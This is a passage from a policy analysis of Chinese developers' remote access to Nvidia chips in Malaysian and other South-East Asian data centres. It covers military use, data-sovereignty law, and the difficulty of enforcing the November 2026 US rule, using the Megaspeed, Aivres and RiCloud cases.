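More computing power generally produces a more capable model, and a developer with spare chips can test more ideas before the final training run. The gain is hard to measure because nobody can compare Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the model Moonshot would have built without Blackwells. DeepSeek has stayed competitive while training in China, though it may have used smuggled chips. Distillation can also make up for some missing hardware.

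Tan doubts that individual renters have enough chips to matter. He says INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. DePue's estimates suggest that a cluster less than twice that size could train a model like K3, but they cover only the final training run. A developer without chips for months of earlier experiments would struggle to design a model worth training.

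**The PLA obtains the models.** McFaul and Bresnick found PLA tenders for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translating, writing documents and analysing flight paths. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training ground that worked with DeepSeek and could attack and penetrate networks. Other units asked for help commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and producing propaganda.

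The Chinese Communist Party made "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian and military institutions, a national strategy in 2015. State-owned companies still lead in supplying AI to the People's Liberation Army, but newer civilian vendors appear to play a substantial part, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the PLA can download them, but it can download foreign open models too. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to do research with Alibaba's Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The second was probably DeepSeek's adaptation of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Computing abroad therefore helps the PLA only to the extent that the best Chinese model is better than the other models the PLA could use. That difference could still be significant,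 since many PLA tenders require domestic technology and a Chinese model is likely to handle Chinese documents better.

The models the PLA has asked for are also not known to have been trained in data centres abroad. DeepSeek, which appears in most of McFaul and Bresnick's examples, reportedly trains in China. Alibaba trains in South-East Asia, but the Financial Times dated the rise in this training to after April 2025. The PLA laboratory asked for Qwen only a month later, so Alibaba had probably trained that version earlier, perhaps in China. Hale's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* summarises a Financial Times report that iFlytek has rented A100s, but does not give their location. None of these cases connects a particular model trained abroad to a particular military system.

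Language models matter to military work. McFaul and Bresnick say the PLA is experimenting with them across many tasks, but they cannot tell from tenders how much it uses them. A translation or document search tool would save staff time without changing the outcome of a battle. A system that found weaknesses in an opponent's networks faster than the opponent could repair them would be much more serious. The Anhui tender shows interest in something like this, but not that the supplier delivered a working system.

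Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* reports Nvidia's view that a few dozen second-hand GPUs would not power advanced military AI, and notes that many records concern a single server with eight chips. Nvidia's argument is weaker for WireScreen's largest contract, a $55 million award by the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, for a cluster of 474 servers. If each server held eight AI chips, the cluster would have about 3,800.

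The number of chips matters less for running a finished model than for training one. With its weights stored at one byte each, K3 would fit in the memory of 20 H200s or about 22 of Huawei's 910C chips, though a working system would need a few more. A PLA unit could therefore run a model of that size for a small staff on three or four servers, which Huawei could supply.

This makes the direct route less useful to the PLA, which has little reason to run a finished model in Malaysia when it can do so at home. But it strengthens the case for controlling training, because Washington has little chance of keeping 30 chips out of a Chinese military base but a better chance of restricting the thousands that a developer needs to train the model.

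### Computing abroad in a war

A military that relied on rented servers would risk losing them during a war. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, and the host government can order it to. Malaysia has already acted under American pressure. After the Megaspeed listing, it advised data centres to cut links with blacklisted companies. A deputy trade minister later told parliament that the government had directed operators using advanced chips to follow the November rule, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If Malaysia wanted to stay neutral in a war over Taiwan, it might resist an American request to expel PLA customers, but it could also see expelling them as part of being neutral.

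Suppliers have less immediate power. Nvidia's pause in server shipments to the region stops data centres from growing, but an operator with spare parts can run its existing chips for years without Nvidia's help.

Undersea cables are another weak point. Beijing has shown that it is able and willing to sabotage them, according to Beyond the Horizon's *2025 USCC Report*, a summary of the US-China commission's findings. Either side might cut cables in a regional war, and China would damage its own access to data centres in Johor if it cut the wrong ones.

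The effect of losing the link abroad would depend on the work. Analysts who query a model all day need a constant connection. A training run needs only occasional commands once the data is in place, and engineers could bring the finished weights home on a few hard drives if the cables were down.

Data centres can also come under attack. In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes came during the war with Iran. Companies had been building data centres in both countries on the assumption that the Gulf was safe enough. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. But the United States would have little reason to bomb a commercial building in Malaysia when it could press the operator or the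 government to cut off one customer.

These dangers apply mainly to the direct route. Once a civilian company has brought a model's weights to China, the PLA can copy them onto its own machines, and no action in Johor can undo that. A war would stop the company from training its next model there, which would matter in a long conflict but hardly at all in a short one. Restricting access after fighting starts would therefore come too late to keep finished models from the PLA.

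Tan nevertheless gives two reasons for waiting. Washington loses the threat of a cutoff once it carries it out, and in the meantime American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese customers of American cloud companies. The intelligence benefit is smaller in Malaysia or Japan, where a local company runs the servers and American surveillance law gives Washington less direct access to them.

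## Who controls the data: a different worry about the same buildings

American officials want to know who uses the chips in a Malaysian data centre, while a hospital or tax office that keeps its records there wants to know who else can read them. That concern would exist even if the building held no AI chips.

### Sovereignty, residency and control of compute

Data sovereignty is a state's power to decide who may hold, read, move or demand the data of its people and institutions. Data residency is the place where the data is stored. *Data sovereignty versus data residency*, an IBM explainer (Kosinski, 2025), calls sovereignty a legal concept and residency a geographical one. Governments often pursue sovereignty through residency rules, also called data localisation, partly because inspectors can check where a server is more easily than who can log in to it.

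ICTA's *Data Sovereignty and Data Localization* (2023), guidance from a Sri Lankan government agency, says that data should be subject to the law of the country where it is collected, stored or processed. If a clinic in Johor takes a scan, stores it in Singapore and pays a company in Shanghai to analyse it, then Malaysia, Singapore and China all have a claim, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

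Politicians sometimes say sovereignty when they mean residency, which concerns only where data is stored. Papua New Guinea launched what it called its first sovereign AI data centre in March 2026, and a minister said, "This is about our data staying within our borders", according to PNG Haus Bung's *Minister Duma commends partnership as PNG launches 1st sovereign AI data centre*. One of the partners was CloudSigma, a foreign cloud company. An administrator on another continent can still read data stored in Port Moresby.

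Control of compute is the power to decide who may use the chips and for what. The November 2026 rule covers only this kind of control. It counts TPP, regardless of what the servers store.

A data centre can put sensitive data at risk without raising concerns about access to AI chips. Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs 200 ordinary servers, none containing an AI chip, that hold the medical records of six million people for a small country's health ministry. The November rule would not apply, and a developer in Beijing would gain no useful computing power from the site. But the company's administrators could copy every record, and the ministry might never find out.

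Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s in Johor and rents them all to a start-up in Shanghai. The start-up is training a model on text from public websites and plans to publish the weights. The chips total about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold, so the Malaysian company needs a licence. But a thief who copied every disk would get only public text and a model the start-up already planned to publish.

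Removing the start-up from Johor would not help the health ministry. A law requiring medical records to stay in the country would not help either, because they are already there. Real sites often combine the two cases. Alibaba's cloud servers in Thailand, for example, could hold a Thai company's accounts and also train a model for a Chinese company.

### What Chinese law asks of companies abroad

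The usual reason for distrusting a Chinese operator is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in Tanner's translation (*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The law also lets the agencies work at home and abroad (Article 10) and lets their officers examine an organisation's files (Article 16) (National People's Congress, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017).

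Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, argues that earlier security laws mainly required people to prevent spying, while this one requires them to help with it. The law does not define "intelligence". Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge, but the law does not specify whether refusing to help counts as obstruction. A company can complain about an improper demand, but Tanner found no procedure for suspending the demand.

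The text also supports a narrower reading. It requires help only "according to law", and under Article 11 the agencies are to collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security. Six million foreign medical records fit that description poorly. But Article 2 connects intelligence work with economic and social development as well as security, so an agency could claim to need almost anything.

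Lawyers disagree about whether these duties still apply to a Chinese company operating in Malaysia. In *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling argues that they could. China's Cybersecurity Law applies only within the country, but the intelligence law has no such limit, and international law generally gives a company the nationality of its headquarters. Even if the law did not bind a foreign subsidiary directly, the Chinese parent could order it to cooperate, or replace its managers with Chinese citizens, whom the law covers wherever they live. The firm worked from an English translation and did not claim to interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

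Huawei argued the opposite. It commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the American telecommunications regulator, the Financial Times reported. Zhong Lun argued that the law has no territorial jurisdiction over Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. Huawei also publicised a review by the law firm Clifford Chance, but it carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*.

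American academics disagreed about Zhong Lun's opinion. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, wrote in remarks reproduced on the web page *Huawei* that he did not find it convincing. He added that Jacques deLisle, of the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei.

The wording of China's 2017 intelligence law may matter less than either side assumes. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, argues that the law confirmed an existing practice. Chinese citizens and companies already could not easily refuse the security services, because the courts are part of the same party-state. People living abroad may have relatives or property in China that officials can use as leverage, whatever passport they hold. If she is right, a health ministry can't count on a legal argument to stop its cloud administrators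 from handing over data, so it should ask what data they could hand over.

This makes some Chinese links more worrying than others. GDS's minority stake in DayOne would be of little use to a Chinese intelligence officer seeking a customer's files, because DayOne's customers run their own servers. Alibaba's Thai cloud is a much clearer concern, because a company with a Chinese parent operates the machines and holds customers' data on them.

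### The American CLOUD Act

Many of the cloud companies operating in Malaysia are American, and American law raises a similar question about them. In 2018 Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which ended a court case over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* explains that a provider served with a valid order must now disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The Act is meant to help investigate serious crime, including terrorism and child abuse, according to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*.

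Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control", as *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) points out, so whether a company must hand over data depends largely on how it has arranged its business. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, in the Columbia Law Review, compares three designs. A provider can scatter pieces of a file across several countries, keep the whole file in one country, or let a local trustee hold the data and decide who sees it. An American court can probably order a company to hand over a file stored in Kuala Lumpur if its staff in Seattle can open it. If a Malaysian trustee controls access, the American company may have nothing to hand over.

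The Act can also apply to foreign companies. Inside Privacy (2019), a law-firm publication, says that an American subsidiary may have to produce data held by its foreign parent if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of it. If a Malaysian business uses a Chinese cloud company with an American subsidiary, both the American and Chinese governments might therefore be able to obtain its records.

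Under the older method, a treaty request, investigators ask the other country's authorities to obtain the evidence. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* says that under the treaty between Canada and the United States, a Canadian court applies Canadian law before anyone has to hand over data. An order under the CLOUD Act goes straight to the company. The Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the other country has a data-access agreement with the United States. Otherwise, the provider must rely on an American court's general respect for foreign law.

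Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats on 23 November 2026 to defend the Act, and cited discussions in Malaysia as a sign that objections were spreading beyond Europe. His cable said that judges review requests under the Act, whereas Chinese companies must hand over data "without any effective appeal rights or due process", according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*. Tanner's reading of the Chinese law largely supports Rubio's claim about Chinese companies.

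But the CLOUD Act covers evidence in criminal cases. The closer American counterpart to China's intelligence law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which, as Tan notes, lets the US government collect intelligence about foreigners outside the United States from American cloud providers. Under the act's best-known programme, a court approves the general procedures each year but does not approve each foreign target. A Malaysian ministry would still find more legal restraints in American law than in Chinese law, though most of them protect Americans.

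European governments are already acting on the worry. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which supports the system that Dutch residents use to log in to tax, health and pension services, and confirmed the decision in October 2026. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* reports no public evidence that American authorities had sought the data. The Dutch objected to what American ownership would make possible, and many governments make the same kind of argument against Huawei. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that in June the European Commission proposed four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, and that American providers could not meet the standards for sensitive government work while the CLOUD Act applied to them. The Commission says the proposal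 keeps the market open to like-minded partners.

### Papua New Guinea, the African Union and TikTok

Huawei built Papua New Guinea's National Data Centre with a $53 million loan from China's Exim Bank. It opened in 2018 to hold the whole government's records. A 65-page review, which the Australian Financial Review reported in August 2020, judged "with high confidence that data flows could be easily intercepted", according to the NZ Herald. The reviewer also found that the security settings would not detect someone logging in remotely. The encryption software was out of date, and support for the firewalls had ended in 2016, two years before the centre opened, according to Capacity. The security systems also differed from the planned design, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Huawei's Papua New Guinea data center security openly broken*.

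The review suggested that Huawei had deliberately deployed weak security, according to RNZ's *Chinese-built data centre in PNG exposed weakness* (2020). Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements. Papua New Guinea's government called the centre a "failed investment", according to The Globe and Mail's *Huawei-built data centre a ‘failed investment,’ Papua New Guinea says* (2020).

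The published findings concern what an intruder could have done, and none of these accounts describes an actual theft. Expired firewalls would have let in any competent intruder, Chinese or not, and poor maintenance explains them at least as well as a plan to spy. A lack of money meant that only a handful of departments had moved in, which limited what anyone could have taken. The reviewer was not neutral either. Papua New Guinea's National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the work, but Australia's foreign ministry hired the contractor, and the Australian High Commission's *Launch of the National Cyber Security Centre* records that Australia had jointly funded the centre. Australia competes with China for influence in the Pacific, which is a reason to want a second opinion, though the dates on the firewalls are easy to check.

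In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde published the best-known African allegation of an actual leak. It reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building, and a Chinese state company had built it. Technicians had reportedly noticed that traffic peaked between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. China's ambassador called the report absurd, and the African Union's chairperson denied it. Le Monde relied on unnamed sources inside the organisation. Their account is specific enough to take seriously, but the African Union's denial is hard to weigh because it had reasons not to offend a donor.

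The worry did not depend on a Chinese owner, operator or tenant in either place. A builder that installs the network equipment can, on purpose or through carelessness, leave a way into the network that remains after the builder has gone.

Regulators have established more about ByteDance's TikTok. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which supervises TikTok for the European Union, fined it €530 million, of which €485 million was for unlawful transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok had stored the data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could read it remotely, and the Commission treated this as a transfer. TikTok maintained that China's intelligence law and several others did not cover such access, but in its own legal assessment it had identified these laws as differing materially from European standards.

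TikTok had also told the inquiry throughout that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found a limited amount on Chinese servers in February, and said it had since deleted the data. The Commission fined TikTok for failing to assess and guard against access by the Chinese state, but did not report any instance of such access. The case is still a warning about promises to keep data in a particular country, because even the company that ran the servers had been wrong about where the data was.

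### What Chinese developers may not take to Malaysia

China's government has the same worry about its own people's data. The NCSC, an American counter-intelligence agency, says that Beijing regards poorly controlled outflows of information as a national security risk (NCSC, 2023). The resulting restrictions also limit what a Chinese company can do with chips in Johor.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires a government security assessment before a company exports "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Under its rules of March 2024, a company also needs an assessment once it has sent personal information about more than a million people abroad since the start of the year. For sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Smaller exports may need only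 a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest need neither. Letting someone abroad open a file stored in China counts as an export. The Irish regulator treated access from China to files stored outside the country in much the same way.

Other laws add vaguer limits. *China's National Security Laws*, by the American research organisation CNA, lists the Data Security Law and the Counterespionage Law among those Beijing can use to stop companies and individuals from sending "sensitive" data abroad. Since its 2023 revision, the Counterespionage Law has covered any document or data related to national security, Carlsson notes, and it does not define the national interests it protects. A cautious company might therefore keep even harmless data in China.

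These rules matter most in the later stages of training. Text from public websites, the main material for pre-training, creates few difficulties, but records of what people ask a chatbot create more. ByteDance's Doubao has far more than a million users, and their questions contain names, illnesses and family quarrels. ByteDance could remove the identifying details first, but that is difficult with free text. The restriction is clearest for clients' private data, which The Irish Times reported must stay in China. It therefore makes sense to pre-train a model in Malaysia on public text, then bring the weights back to China and finish training there on private data.

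Serving users is restricted in the same way. If ByteDance answered Doubao's Chinese users from Johor, every question would leave China. Chips in Malaysia are therefore a poor substitute for chips in China for running inference for the home market. China's data rules thus add to the effect of US export controls, though nobody has measured by how much.

Carrying a hard drive abroad is as much an export as sending a file over a cable, so the engineers who took 80 terabytes to Malaysia in suitcases did not avoid these rules by doing so. Their spreadsheets may have contained nothing that needed approval, but the published account does not describe the contents in enough detail to tell.

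Chinese law may also restrict what a Chinese tenant tells its data centre provider. Under State Council regulations described in Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), the Ministry of Justice can identify foreign measures as "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". One of its tests is whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct it is regulating. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* warns that complying with a foreign law can create risks under Chinese law. If the ministry applied the label to the November rule, a Chinese tenant that answered a Malaysian provider's questions about its owners could face legal trouble in China. The same test also raises a question about China's own intelligence law. On Mannheimer Swartling's reading, that law reaches foreign subsidiaries through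 the location of their parent's headquarters, which is also how BIS decides whom the November rule restricts.

### Where the remedies conflict

| Concern | Who is at risk | What they could lose | Relation to the facility that matters | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | American AI developers and, on Washington's account, American security | The lead in AI | Tenancy: who rents the chips, and how many | Limits on large rentals to Chinese companies |
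| Military use | Countries that might fight China, or a state it has armed | Military advantage | Tenancy, including through front companies, and the tenant's ties to the PLA | Checks on the real user; limits on training, because finished models are easy to copy |
| Data | People and institutions whose records are in the building | Secrecy, and the power to decide who sees the records | Operation of the servers, the operator's parent, and who built the network | Encryption with keys that the customer holds; an operator with no foreign parent; independent security audits |

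Chip controls meant to address the compute concern can make the data concern worse. The November rule makes it harder for Malaysian cloud companies than for American-owned ones to import advanced chips. A Malaysian ministry that wants to run AI on its own records will therefore find it easier to use an American provider, which must obey the CLOUD Act. If the ministry wants a provider outside American law, it may have to wait for that provider to get an American licence to import the chips.

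The ministry could also turn to Huawei, whose chips Malaysia has already considered for a government AI programme. Tan reports that some analysts expect restrictions on cloud access to push countries towards Chinese equipment, although Huawei has few chips to spare for export. The ministry could use Chinese chips without giving anyone in China access to its data if its own staff installed and maintained the system. Papua New Guinea's experience suggests that small governments will find that hard.

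Checking customers can also weaken their privacy. Cloud companies generally say that they do not look at what customers run, partly for privacy reasons, though Tan notes that they are able to. A provider that had to distinguish a video recommender from a chatbot in training might need to look. It would be inspecting Malaysian and Indonesian customers too, and an American agency could ask to see the results. Encryption that kept a foreign administrator out of the hospital's files would also hide the content of a Chinese tenant's work, though the provider could still count the chips.

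Data localisation can increase the supply of chips for rent. A government that requires its citizens' data to be processed at home needs computing capacity there, but a small country's ministries will rarely keep a modern cluster busy all day. The operator then has a strong incentive to rent out the idle hours, and Chinese developers have been paying well.

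## Whether remote access can be policed

A data-centre operator with idle chips has little reason to ask whom a well-paying customer works for. To enforce the November 2026 rule, BIS needs to know who ultimately owns each customer, how much computing power it uses and, because recommender systems are exempt, what it uses that power for. Each company in the supply chain knows part of this and relies on the others for the rest.

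### Who knows what

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and which server builders and distributors bought them. The server builders know where they shipped the machines. The data centre's owner can measure how much electricity a hall uses, but may know nothing about who logs in to its tenant's servers.

The cloud company is best placed to monitor remote access. It creates the accounts and bills for the hours, so it knows exactly how much each customer uses, and it could look at what they run. But it usually knows who owns a customer only from public registers and documents the customer provides.

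| | Who owns the customer | How much it uses | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Relies on server builders and distributors | Knows only its own sales | Does not know |
| Server builder | Relies on the data centre's checks | Knows how many servers it shipped | Relies on the data centre |
| Building owner | Knows its tenant, often not the tenant's customers | Can measure electricity | Does not know |
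| Cloud company | Has the customer's own documents | Knows exactly | Can inspect, or guess from the pattern of use |
| Host government | Can search its own company register | Has customs records of imported chips | Would have to ask the cloud company |

Host governments have rarely asked data centre operators who their customers are. In late November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers and most operators had promised those customers confidentiality.

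### One invented order, from California to Johor

Suppose that in January 2027 a Malaysian cloud company orders 125 servers, holding 1,000 B200 chips, from a server builder in California. It will install them in a rented hall in Johor. The chips total 36 million TPP, three times the threshold in the rule.

The chip order needs a licence because it is going to Malaysia. The server builder asks the cloud company for its customer checks, and the cloud company names a bank in Kuala Lumpur, an Indonesian online shop and a Singapore start-up that designs batteries. The start-up, which will take most of the chips, belongs to an AI developer in Hangzhou.

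Singapore's company register lists the start-up's only shareholder as a company in the British Virgin Islands, which does not publish its companies' owners. The start-up's director signs a false statement that the owner is a Singapore investor. The cloud company files the statement and sends a copy to the server builder, which attaches it to the licence application. Three companies and BIS now hold the same false statement, although nobody after the director has lied. Comparing their files would not expose the lie, because the files all agree.

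The cloud company could also lie, by writing that the start-up will use 300 chips (10.8 million TPP) and then giving it 800. The server builder would have no way to see this. The landlord couldn't tell from the hall's power draw, which is about 1.8 megawatts at full load whichever customer is using the servers.

A customer can easily misstate what it is using the chips for. Simulating a battery and training a language model can both keep hundreds of chips busy for weeks and send heavy traffic between them. An engineer at the cloud company could probably tell them apart by examining the programs, but would first need a reason to look. A developer's staff in Hangzhou can also connect through a rented machine in Singapore, so that the log-in records contain only a Singapore address.

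The answers could also all be true in January and false by August. If the bank stops renting chips and the cloud company gives those chips, and others, to a tenant from Beijing, the rule treats the change as a transfer that may need a new licence. Only the cloud company and the tenant would know about it.

Payments are harder to disguise. At $3 an hour for each chip, 800 B200s cost about $1.75 million a month, a large sum for a small battery company, and someone has to send it the money. Larger orders are also easier to notice. Aolani's plan for 36,000 B200s involved 500 racks and several banks, and a newspaper investigated it before the hardware was in place. Enforcers therefore have a good chance of finding a cluster that could train a leading model, but are unlikely to find a few hundred chips just above the limit.

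### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS, and press reports have called it the largest such importer in South-East Asia. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remains its largest customer. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

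American investigators have focused instead on the suspicion that Megaspeed moved chips into China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*. BIS agents then inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department later took the lead, and in November 2026 the two departments confirmed a criminal investigation. In a joint statement, they referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", but they had announced no charges against Megaspeed by the end of that month.

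Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that its review found no diversion. These statements are hard to reconcile with the roughly 50,000 imported chips that Nvidia could not account for, unless those were in transit or in storage. Even if inspectors found every chip, counting them would not show who was using them remotely.

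Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, while C4ADS found ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Both could be right, because a shareholder from one country can hold shares for someone from another. An exporter checking Megaspeed under the new rule would have to choose between these accounts, and would miss Alibaba's loan if it checked only the shareholders.

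Speedmatrix went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, either directly or through third parties, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. If so, the shipments were not evasion, and one part of the department was permitting shipments to a company that another part was investigating.

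BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in a rule filed on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS did not find that diversion had occurred. One of the seven is Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that had paid Megaspeed in advance for computing. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion a mistake and said Apex had never redirected controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. A company that only rented computing would have had no chips to redirect, so the listing makes sense only if BIS suspects that Apex did more than rent, or is using an anti-smuggling measure to stop a large rental.

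### Aivres

Aivres is a Californian server builder formerly called Inspur Systems. In August 2023, five months after the US blacklisted the Chinese parent, an Inspur company used the new name for its American arm in an interim report, according to Asia Times. BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it has not listed Aivres.

The New York Times found that Aivres kept the same offices and staff and still served its parent's global business, according to Eastern Mirror. Trade records show that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, which went to Megaspeed and Aolani in Malaysia, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*. Aivres may have been one of the third parties,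 because the records end in the same month as the eight months of shipments to Speedmatrix, but the matching dates don't prove it.

It is unclear who owns Aivres now. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* calls it a subsidiary of Inspur. PC Gamer, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent company, and a commentator quoted by Asia Times thinks Aivres is no longer a subsidiary. Its ownership could determine whether it has a Chinese ultimate parent, but journalists with trade records and company filings have not settled the question.

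The Wall Street Journal also traced the sale of 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, which sold them in 32 racks to an Indonesian telecoms company, whose customer was the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. INF Tech used the chips in Indonesia, although PC Gamer reported that they reached China. Each seller knew its own buyer, but only the telecoms company needed to know about INF Tech. Until November 2026, nobody in the chain clearly needed a licence.

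The invented order relied on a server builder that would pass on whatever customer checks it received. A builder with ties to a blacklisted group might have a motive to ask even fewer questions, although an American company that ignored a warning sign would face severe penalties.

### RiCloud

RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its founding. It later became a "preferred" partner with early access to the best chips. Its parent is Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), for which C4ADS examined ownership records, identified RiCloud and Aivres as Nvidia customers with Chinese ownership.

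CBS News also found that RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips, in a $120 million deal, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. At eight chips a server, that makes 2,400 chips and about 130 million TPP, almost 11 times the threshold. Agencia may be moving into computing, or it may be a middleman leasing the servers for a customer it has already found. The American government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

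Nvidia correctly counts its sales to RiCloud as American, since the chips go to a company in California. An export controller would see nothing until RiCloud shipped the servers abroad. If it did, it would not get the easier treatment that American-owned data centres get in Malaysia and the other four listed countries, because its parent is Chinese. The November rule would not apply to servers that stayed in California, however many Chinese developers logged in.

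Nvidia's partner labels are not much help in vetting buyers. Nvidia lists almost 1,000 partners, and The Wire China found that at least 23 of the Chinese ones had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List. Not all of the contracts involved Nvidia products.

### What the host governments will do

American agents cannot enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent, so enforcement there depends largely on whether Malaysia wants to cooperate. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

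In July 2025, a month after saying that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. Chips that stay in Johor need no such permit, even if someone in Beijing uses them remotely.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a law would require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. He said some companies had rented space, brought in chips and later re-exported them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the 117 data-centre projects Malaysia has approved are running. Johari suggested that American officials who wanted confirmation could "always check with the government", which would leave inspections to Malaysia.

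On 12 November Johari's position was that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Twelve days later, just after the American listing, he said agencies were verifying the facts and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

Malaysia has told operators to comply with the American rule but has not adopted it. The disclosure law will cover only chips under American export controls, and the Digital Ministry expects to put its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Operators with large Chinese customers must have American licences by 17 February, so many will probably have to answer questions from BIS before Malaysian law requires them to answer Malaysia's. BIS has also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and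 Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). A minister who objected to the rule's reach would put the $100 billion at risk.

Singapore's government has said that it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it will act against companies that use deception to get round them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The police investigation of Megaspeed that began in December 2025 also concerns corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, according to China Money Network.

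Under this approach, a Singapore company that rents chips to ByteDance and tells its supplier has committed no fraud. But suppliers must now ask every buyer about Chinese customers, which gives buyers more occasions to lie. The American rule could therefore lead to more prosecutions in Singapore, even if Singapore adopts none of it.

### The tools

Customer checks depend on the customer's honesty, as the battery company's director showed. To deter suppliers from staying ignorant, BIS presumes that a supplier who ships without getting answers knew of the forbidden use.

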